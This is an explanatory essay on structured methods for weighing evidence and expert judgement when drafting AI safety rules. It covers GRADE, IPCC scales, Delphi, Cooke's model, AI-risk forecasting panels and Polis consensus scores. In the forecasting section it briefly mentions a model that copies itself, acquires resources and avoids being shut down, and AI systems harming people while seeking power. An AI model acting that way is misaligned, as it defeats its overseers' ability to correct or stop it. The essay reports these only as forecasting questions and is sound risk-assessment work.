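A subcommittee had proposed a strong recommendation for steroids. All 21 voters supported steroids, but only five wanted a strong recommendation, so the panel made a weak one. On antibiotics, nine were for, nine against and four neutral, so the panel ended the debate without making a recommendation.

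The panel recommended activated protein C weakly, with 21 of 22 votes in favour. In 2011 the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew the drug after a new trial found that it didn't save lives. The near-unanimous vote had been misleading, but by calling its recommendation weak, the panel had at least told doctors that it wasn't sure.

Other panels set different thresholds. WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* asks for consensus and allows a two-thirds vote if that fails. A *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on back pain used a 60% vote to settle individual judgements on the form and recorded the differing views. The *European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition* and its North American counterpart required 75% agreement on the exact wording of their guideline on constipation in children. A text with 70% support would therefore pass WHO's vote but miss the paediatric societies'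 threshold, regardless of the evidence behind it.

Each of these votes concerns a single recommendation, unlike the European votes on whole standards, and the voters have just gone through the same summary of the evidence.

### The climate panel's separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, often deals with questions that nobody can study in a randomised trial. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that IPCC authors look for reasoned agreement instead of voting. If they can't agree, they may describe the competing interpretations. They also use standard terms to express how uncertain they are.

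Under a guidance note that the IPCC adopted in 2010, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these ratings determine their confidence in a finding, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. The agreement rating can show that specialists draw opposite conclusions from plenty of good research. A policymaker would want to know that, and GRADE's single level can hide it.

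Likelihood has a separate scale, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The note warns authors not to read a level of confidence as a probability.

The IPCC's 2021 report projects that the sea will likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres can't be ruled out, because scientists don't understand well enough how the ice sheets will behave. "Low confidence" here means that the probability of such a rise is unknown. An engineer who took it to mean "improbable" might build a sea wall a metre too low.

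### How drafters could grade an objection

No AI standards body, regulator or company appears to decide objections to its texts by grading the evidence in this way. The chairs of the EU code of practice explained many of their changes, and the editors in the European AI committee propose an answer to every comment, but neither procedure includes rating how certain the claims are. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bommasani considers the best summary of the evidence for AI policy, selects sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, but it doesn't rule on disputes over drafts.

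Bommasani found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, and proposed that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, start one modeled on the IPCC. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, also inspired by the IPCC, but it assesses research and wouldn't decide the wording of a standard. Grading objections to AI policy texts is therefore a proposal borrowed from medicine, and it has no track record in AI policy.

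Suppose that the drafters of the invented clause try it anyway, on the eight submissions that complain about poor tests.

They first restate the objection as a claim that could turn out to be false. "Current tests predict real harm poorly" is too vague, because it doesn't say how poorly or compared with what. A better version might be "In its first five years, the clause will make little or no difference to the number of serious incidents that new models cause." This compares the clause with having no clause, which matters because evaluators may miss many dangers, but without the clause outsiders might not have looked for any. The objectors should confirm that the new wording is what they meant, since a drafter could easily restate an objection in a form that's easier to reject.

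Next, someone searches for all the relevant evidence, including studies that the eight didn't send and studies that contradict them. The drafters should also ask developers for unpublished results, so that an objector doesn't lose because an opponent has kept the best evidence private.

Suppose the search finds five laboratory studies in which researchers trained two versions of a model and compared how they behaved. The GRADE working group wrote its starting levels for studies of patients, so the drafters would have to decide where experiments on software belong. They might start at high, because the researchers controlled what differed between the versions. They would then take off two levels for indirectness, leaving low certainty, because the models were smaller than those the clause covers and the studies measured wrong answers to test questions instead of real incidents. Another grader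 might treat the studies as observational, start at low and end at very low.

The drafters then estimate the effect, ideally as the number of incidents the clause would prevent. With five indirect studies, they may be able to give only a rough probability that the objectors' claim is right, perhaps between 30% and 80%. They can ask specialists for such figures in a structured way.

Finally, they record the value judgement separately. Some people would think a month's wait for every new model was worth it even if the clause would probably prevent only one serious incident in five years. If a drafter mixes that opinion into the evidence grade, nobody can later tell whether the clause survived because the studies were weak or because the drafters cared a lot about safety.

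### A score that goes wrong

An official with a long list of objections and little time may want a single number for each. One tempting formula multiplies the size of the harm by the quality of the evidence. Suppose that harms run from 0 to 10, and that high certainty counts as 1, moderate as 0.75, low as 0.5 and very low as 0.1. With invented ratings, the three objections to the clause score as follows:

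| Objection | Size of harm | Evidence grade | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The clause delays small developers | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Current tests predict real harm poorly | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Access raises the risk of model theft | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Theft comes last, although it would do by far the most damage. But the official chose 0.1 for very low certainty more or less arbitrarily. With 0.2 instead, theft would score 1.8 and come first, even though the evidence about it had not changed.

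The choice of 0.1 or 0.2 is only part of the problem. The formula also treats low certainty as if it were low probability. Multiplying a harm of 9 by 0.1 would make sense if theft had a 10% chance of happening, but the low grade means only that any estimate of that chance could be far off. The true chance could be much higher or much lower, yet the formula always lowers the score.

Suppose security researchers study the evaluators' systems for years and establish beyond reasonable doubt that the chance of theft is one in 1,000. The certainty is now high, so the grade rises to 1 and theft scores 9, ten times its original score. Theft now ranks as the most serious objection on the list, even though the research showed that it will almost certainly not happen.

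### Ranges instead of a single score

The fix is to estimate the probability directly, as a range, and report the certainty beside it without multiplying the two. In the table below, "chance" means the probability that, in the clause's first five years, the harm happens or the objectors' claim is right. These figures are invented too.

| Objection | Size of harm | Chance | Size × chance | Certainty |
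|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Delay | 2 | 70–90% | 1.4–1.8 | Moderate |
| Poor tests | 3 | 30–80% | 0.9–2.4 | Low |
| Theft | 9 | 1–30% | 0.09–2.7 | Very low |

The three ranges overlap so much that the objections could rank in any order, and the range for theft extends both lower and higher than the other two. Officials can't get a definite ranking from these ranges, but the ranges fairly reflect what the drafters know.

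The table does show which facts would settle the order. If the chance of theft is below 10%, theft comes last regardless of the other two, because 9 × 0.1 is 0.9, the bottom of the range for poor tests. If the chance is above about 27%, theft comes first, because 9 × 0.27 is just over 2.4, the top of that range. Between those figures, its place depends on the other two. The drafters therefore don't need a precise probability. They could ask security specialists the easier question of whether the chance is clearly below one in ten or clearly above one in four.

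They may not need to rank the objections. If they add "without transferring the weights" to the clause, and this brings the chance of theft down to 2% at most, the top of the theft objection's range drops from 2.7 to 0.18. The change might have little downside if most tests can run on the developer's own computers. The remedy matters as well as the rank, because an easy fix can make even the lowest-ranked objection worth accepting, while the highest-ranked one may have to go unresolved if the only remedy is to abandon the clause.

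Someone still has to decide which part of a range to act on. A cautious drafter will use the top of the range for theft, while one who worries about burdening industry may use the middle. Neither is misreading the evidence, so the choice is a value judgement.

### Choosing the weights

Critics of such scores object that the person who chooses the numbers decides which objection wins. The tables give theft a harm size of 9 and delay a size of 2, which means that a stolen frontier model is only four and a half times as bad as a month's wait for small developers. If the drafters thought it was 50 times as bad, theft would need a size of 100, which a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't allow. With that size and everything else unchanged, theft would come first as soon as its chance exceeded 2.4%, so the official who drew up the scale may have decided the result without noticing.

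The usual reply is to publish the weights, preferably before the submissions arrive, so that nobody can choose them to get the result they want. Moberg and colleagues suggest that a panel facing a difficult or disputed decision explicitly consider how much weight to give each criterion. The drafters can also run a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other reasonable numbers, and place some trust in the order if it stays the same under all of them.

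The naive score fails this test. A stricter grader might rate the cost surveys as low instead of moderate, which would cut the score for the objection about delay from 1.5 to 1 and leave the objection about poor tests as the sole leader. A small change to the grade for the objection about theft would put it first. Publishing these results would warn readers not to rely on the order, but the drafters still wouldn't know which weights are right, and people who disagree about the weights will also disagree about which alternatives are reasonable to try.

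Objections based on values, such as the complaint that small developers shouldn't have to bear the cost of a month's delay, have no evidence grade. If only graded claims earn points, these objections score nothing, and objectors will learn to present their values as predictions. For example, instead of saying that a proposal is unfair to small firms, they will claim that it will destroy the European AI industry and commission a forecast to support the claim.

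The Evidence to Decision form handles this better than a score does because it has separate rows for values, fairness and acceptability. Drafters could accept every claim about cost in the sixty submissions and still reply that the protection is worth it. The submitters might be angry, but they would know that the disagreement wasn't about the surveys.

Powerful objectors can exploit the acceptability row. If a large company threatens not to sign a voluntary code, the code becomes less acceptable to a key stakeholder, and the panel would have to count that against the text. Such threats already influence drafting, as some critics of the EU code argued, so recording them where everyone else can see them might be an improvement.

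### Who pays for the studies

A wealthy objector can also pay for evidence. A trade association could commission ten surveys on delay, while the two people who fear theft can't see the developers' security records. Objections with better-funded research would then score higher for certainty, and the best-funded one could defeat a clause.

Medicine has long dealt with selective publication. Schünemann and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials submitted to the US drug regulator, which judged 38 positive and 36 negative. Researchers published 37 of the positive trials but only 14 of the negative ones, so a doctor who read the journals would have seen mostly positive results.

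GRADE allows raters to lower the certainty when they suspect that studies are missing, and *Core GRADE 4* names small industry-funded studies as a reason for suspicion. Ten surveys from one trade association would therefore count for less. But lowering the certainty can't replace research that nobody has done, and the drafters would still need the data to know what the unpublished results were. If a developer refuses to share its records of attempted break-ins, the drafters should leave the range for theft wide and not treat the missing records as a sign that nothing happened.

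Moberg and colleagues want panels that grade evidence to consider conflicts of interest separately for each question, since a member may have a stake in only some of the decisions. A member with a conflict may only need to declare it, or may have to leave the discussion of one question or of the whole guideline. In AI, strict exclusion would rule out many of the people who understand how evaluators work with a frontier model, because they have worked for a developer or an evaluator. A panel could instead let them explain the evidence and have others assign the grade.

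The sepsis campaign had faced accusations that drug companies influenced its earlier guidelines. For the 2008 edition, it relied on private voting and a carefully chosen panel. Jaeschke concedes that open voting might have restrained members with conflicts of interest, but thinks members speak more freely when their votes are private. A body that writes AI standards would face the same choice, but its rules may bind the voters' employers.

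### Do trained raters agree?

If two people grade the same studies differently, the result depends on who did the grading. Reem Mustafa and colleagues tested GRADE for this problem in 2013 with 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, the participants rated the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE.

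The reliability of two raters working from general impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the members, where 1 is perfect agreement. GRADE raised this to 0.66 and 0.72. With four raters it reached 0.84 and 0.79, but letting pairs of raters discuss the evidence and agree on a joint rating brought no improvement. The students did nearly as well with GRADE as the members, who had developed it. Experience alone didn't improve agreement, since the members agreed slightly less than the students when both relied on impressions.

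Nancy Berkman and colleagues tested a related system, used by a US health agency, the same year and got less reassuring results. Experienced reviewers sometimes drew very different conclusions from the same evidence. They agreed reasonably well on straightforward sets of randomised trials whose results they could combine statistically, but less well when they had to combine trials with observational studies or when the studies had measured an outcome in different ways.

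Evidence on AI safety looks much more like the cases that divided Berkman's reviewers. An objection about poor tests might rest on two laboratory experiments, a survey of evaluators and one company's account of an incident, each with its own definition of harm. Nobody has measured how closely trained raters would agree when grading such a mix, and the agreement figures from Mustafa's study are probably too high for this kind of evidence.

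Schünemann and colleagues see GRADE's main merit as making people state their judgements openly so that others can challenge them. They don't promise that raters will agree. Drafters who borrow the system could have two people grade each objection separately and publish both results. The effect of a disagreement then depends on how the drafters use the grade. If one rater calls the evidence on theft very low and the other calls it low, the naive score for theft is 0.9 under the first grade and 4.5 under the second, while the table of ranges differs by one word in the last column.

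## Using expert judgement where studies are missing

The 1–30% chance of model theft in the last table was invented. Drafters of a real clause would have to estimate the range, and without incident data they may have to ask people who know how evaluators store models and how thieves break in. In an ordinary meeting, though, the most senior person tends to sway the others, and many specialists are overconfident in their numbers. Researchers have developed several procedures to deal with these problems.

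### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer privately. The facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers without names, ideally with the reasons behind them, and asks again. After two or three rounds, the mean or median of the last answers becomes the group's estimate. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can change their minds without embarrassment.

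Suppose seven security specialists estimate the chance that someone steals a frontier model through an evaluator's access in the first five years of the invented clause. Their first estimates are 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30%, with a median of 5%. The three specialists with the lowest estimates explain that they assumed evaluators would only send questions to the model, while the three with the highest assumed evaluators would receive the weights. The clause doesn't specify which, so the facilitator splits the question in two. In the second round, the median is 15% if evaluators receive the weights and 1% if they don't. The first estimates differed mostly because the specialists read the clause differently, so the drafters now have a good reason to add "without transferring the weights".

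In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi with simpler ways of using a group. In 12 studies, Delphi did better than averaging the answers of people who had no contact with each other, though seven of those results were qualified, for example because the advantage appeared only on some questions. It did worse in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Many of the studies used students and questions with answers in an almanac, such as the diameter of Jupiter, so they are weak evidence about five-year forecasts by security specialists. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

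The kind of feedback panel members receive seems to matter. In one of Rowe and Wright's own experiments, people who saw only the group's average changed their answers more than people who saw the others' reasons, but the changes didn't tend to make their answers more accurate. When people who saw reasons changed their answers, they usually moved closer to the truth. A panel that circulates only averages may therefore reach agreement because its members conform to the average.

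Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts from different fields and usually three rounds. The facilitator should stop when the answers are stable, even if they are still far apart. If people have solid reasons for different forecasts, more rounds would only pressure them to agree.

### Letting the experts talk

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that includes a discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two. The experts then discuss each other's answers, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

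The fourth number makes the ranges comparable. An expert who is 60% sure of a range means something different from one who is 90% sure of it, so analysts can stretch or shrink every range to the same level, such as 80%:

adjusted low = best − (best − low) × 80 / confidence

adjusted high = best + (high − best) × 80 / confidence

For example, an expert might put the chance of theft at 10%, with a range of 4–25% and 60% confidence. The adjusted range is 2–30%. This rule is rough, since uncertainty doesn't really grow in a straight line, but averaging the unadjusted ranges would reward experts for giving narrow ranges with low confidence.

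### Testing the experts first

Delphi and IDEA panels normally count every expert equally. Rowe and Wright defend this because organisers rarely know who the best forecasters are. The statistician Roger Cooke's "classical model" is meant to identify them. Experts answer test questions from their own field alongside the real ones. The analyst knows the test answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. A test question for the theft panel might be how many of last year's reported break-ins at cloud companies began with a contractor's stolen password.

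For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Cooke's first measure, calibration (also called statistical accuracy), compares those shares with what happened. For N test questions, the analyst calculates

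D = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four intervals,

where p is the expected share and s the actual one. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Two invented experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten test questions. The truth falls below Anna's range once, above it once, and in each of the two middle intervals four times. Her D is 0.9 and her calibration score is 0.83. The truth falls below Ben's range three times, above it three times, and in each middle interval twice. His D is 15 and his score is about 0.002, so his ranges are almost certainly too narrow.

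The second measure, information, is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges, because an answer of "between 0 and 100%" is always correct but useless. The analyst compares each answer with an even spread over all the values under consideration. In the simplest case, where an expert spreads the probability evenly over a fraction r of those values, the information score is ln(1/r). Anna would score 0.69 if her answers covered half the values, and Ben would score 2.3 if his covered a tenth.

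An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. Even without a cut-off, Anna would get more than 99% of the weight, although Ben's answers look more precise.

Testing experts' accuracy seems worthwhile, because Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Drafters who ask only one respected specialist will therefore often get a range that is less reliable than it seems.

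Showing that the weights improve a panel's answers is harder, because the true answers to the real questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked the result on the rest. The same 33 studies, from 2006 to 2015, had panels of four to 21 experts and seven to 17 test questions. When the weights were calculated from 80% of the test questions, weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of weighted panels scoring better in 26 or more studies would be 0.001.

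However, the weighted panels scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Their calibration on the remaining questions was worse, at about 75% of the score for equal weights. That may be a good trade-off for someone estimating repair costs, but a drafter worried about a rare disaster has more to fear from a range that is too narrow and might reasonably prefer equal weights.

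Cooke, who invented the method, also has an interest in the result. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, which left out one test question at a time, favoured Cooke's weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that such a check is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong. The objection is sound, but the method has a more important problem when applied to AI, because test questions have to be about things that have already happened or soon will. Someone who knows a lot about stolen passwords may know no more than anyone else about the theft of a frontier model.

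### Panels on AI risk

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much language models help criminals create malware. They told cybersecurity experts to assume that a criminal group has a 25% chance of success without a model. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

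Seven experts completed the two-hour online workshop, and the researchers later excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of late 2024 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts had worked in two groups, and their answers on the fourth task show what the discussion did:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
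| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Views converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model able to solve such a task would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems that the exercises leave out. With only five people, the gap could have widened by chance. Still, anyone who consulted only one group would have found near-agreement and missed the other view.

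The two groups had the same test results but disagreed about what those results meant for real attacks, a problem known in GRADE as indirectness. Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking exercises wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommend studies that directly measure how much better people do with a model's help.

Experts in later studies gave more detailed estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts took part in two rounds. One scenario, about ransomware attacks on smaller firms, had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts worked through the rounds in their own time over a longer period. This is an improvement on the 15 minutes per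 task allowed in the earlier workshop, but a committee with more than 1,000 comments could use this process for only a few of them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Delphi study, compared 24 kinds of AI risk. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk in their area, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments added no new measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, falling to 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic" efforts to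 reduce the risk.

The confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how widely the answers varied. Individual experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, even after three rounds.

The experts agreed more about who is exposed to the risks. Saeri and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers think better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but not about who should be responsible for reducing the risks. For example, whether a company that rents out computers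 should answer for what its customers' AI systems do is largely a question of values, which another round of estimates wouldn't settle.

Drafters should be careful with the probabilities. The experts had no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey also left "pragmatic" efforts undefined, so each expert could have had different measures in mind. Drafters therefore can't use the fall from 21.5% to 12% to work out how much any particular clause would help.

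A panel can also rate policies directly. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that maps disagreements without trying to reduce them. Of 203 experts on European AI policy invited in 2024, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Respondents largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than technical details in keeping AI regulation useful as the technology changes. They also thought some desirable policies, such as giving citizens a larger role, were unlikely to happen.

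The second round had new questions, and only 12 people took part in both, so the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Only two responses in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The results are therefore a better guide to which arguments exist than to how many people hold them. Identifying the arguments is mostly what a Policy Delphi is for.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes using Delphi to check safety measures. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and it may depend on a promise, for example that the company will take the system offline within a day if the argument fails. Someone has to estimate how likely the company's executives are to keep that promise, given what they would lose by keeping it. The paper suggests using copies of a language model as the panel, with a setting that varies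 how random their answers are. This would cost little, but copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, as Condorcet's voters would if they all relied on one study.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who strongly disagreed about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, because the opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. A forecasting tournament the year before had found the same division between AI specialists and general forecasters, and neither side had persuaded the other.

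Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events, and two were specialists.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The median estimates barely moved towards each other:

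| | Start | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of the change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

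The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected something more intelligent to put humans in similar danger.

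The two groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. But the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

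Most of the other strong cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems that did harm while seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people often bring up in this debate, were a weak crux for both groups. Each group would also learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, which suggests that people partly rely on those they trust.

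The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. The groups disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

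The gap between the two sides' risk estimates may matter less than it seems for someone drafting a safety rule. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". If both sides would support a clause at their own estimates, the drafters don't have to decide whose estimate is right. They would have to decide if the clause were so burdensome that only a risk of several per cent could justify it.

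The researchers published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). These forecasts are now more than three years old, but the later Delphi study suggests that specialists and forecasters still see the risks differently. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting studies estimated a 0.01–0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below their own panel's averages. Part of the difference arises because one of the earlier studies defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, rather than one million.

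### Choosing between proposals

Drafters have to choose between two proposals more often than they have to estimate a probability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports how consistently people and AI models make such choices about AI safety research. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

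Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the team counted only judgements made with strong confidence. Dropping the less confident judgements probably accounts for some of the rise. But the team compared each pair's answers with those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the same discussion, so the rise doesn't just reflect partners persuading each other, as agreement in the malware groups may have. Some initial disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

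The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Humans agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, that figure could be off by about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance.

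The models may be able to do better than this. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the humans seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. With more time and better information, both the humans and the model might have judged differently.

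The test also measures whether a model agrees with experts, not whether the experts were right. Nobody carried out the competing projects to see which produced more, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have made the better choice. Policy proposals also involve disputes about values, and experts may agree on these simply because they have similar jobs and interests.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to let an AI model's preference decide which objection changes a safety text, and nearly as good a reason not to rely on one expert's score. Several people could score the objections separately, discuss them and score them again, noting how confident they are. They shouldn't expect to reach 77% agreement, because that figure excludes close calls and uncertain judgements. Drafters have to decide those cases too, and the objection about theft would probably be one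 of them.

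## Finding proposals that divided groups both accept

Better estimates can't settle whether small developers should pay for a safety check, and a vote decides it in favour of the larger side. "Bridging" methods look for proposals that people on both sides already support. The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, open-source software from 2012. Governments, political movements and AI companies have used it to collect opinions from hundreds or thousands of people at a time.

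### How Polis sorts people into groups

An organiser describes a topic and usually writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit new ones of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

*Polis*, a 2021 paper by the software's makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explains how the software processes votes. It enters them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, counting an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

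It then turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five groups. The software uses only the votes, without any data on which company people work for or which party they support.

In 2015 the vTaiwan project used Polis for a debate about whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. After the organisers removed unclear or repetitive statements and people who had cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against.

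### The group-aware consensus score

Polis can rank statements by how much support they have in every group. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

P = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The group-aware consensus score is the product of these probabilities over all the groups. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing extreme estimates. If nobody in a group has voted, the estimate for that group is one half. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives the same formula under a slightly different name.

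Suppose that 100 people form a group of 90 and a group of 10, and that everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Statement one | 80 | 2 | 82% | 0.22 |
| Statement two | 60 | 7 | 67% | 0.44 |

Statement one scores 81/92 × 3/12, or 0.22, and statement two scores 61/92 × 8/12, or 0.44. Statement one is more popular overall, but statement two ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it. If all ten members of the small group rejected a statement, it couldn't score above 0.083, even if the other 90 all supported it. The organiser still decides what to do with the ranking, so the ten don't have a veto.

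*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a simpler measure, the lowest level of agreement in any group. Statement one gets 20% and statement two gets 67%, so the order is the same. This measure makes it easier to compare conversations with different numbers of groups, because a statement that 80% of every group supports gets 80% however many groups there are. Its Polis score falls from about 0.64 with two groups to 0.33 with five.

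### What the score leaves out

A high score shows that people in every group agree with a statement, but they may all be wrong. If both groups believed that current tests predict real harm well, a statement to that effect would score highly even if studies had found the opposite.

Like a majority vote, the score doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Small and colleagues wanted to let participants mark a statement as important to them, but the version of Polis they describe doesn't allow it.

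Passes lower the score as much as disagreements do, because they count as votes but not as agreements. This is a problem for technical warnings. Suppose 20 of 60 people in one group and 15 of 40 in another agree that evaluators shouldn't receive a copy of a model's weights, and everyone else passes because they don't know what weights are. The statement scores 0.13, although nobody opposes it. Without the passes, it would score 0.90.

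The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had divided the 100 people in the first example into two groups of 50, each with half of the former minority, statement one would have had about 41 supporters in each group and scored 0.65. Statement two would have had 33 in one and 34 in the other and scored 0.44. Statement one would now rank first, with the same votes.

Real groupings can be this sensitive to how the software calculates them. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, building on the previous result each time, so the final groups depend partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, and a higher number in most of the others.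 Neither number is necessarily better, but a drafter who publishes a ranking should check whether it holds under a different grouping.

Polis also influences which statements people see. Under its usual formula, a statement that its first ten voters all support is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that they all reject, other things being equal. Passes do even more damage. By the same formula, the popular statement is more than 14,000 times as likely to come up as one on which all ten passed. The warning about weights might therefore disappear before it reached the few people who understood it. (From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug made Polis show all statements with equal probability.)

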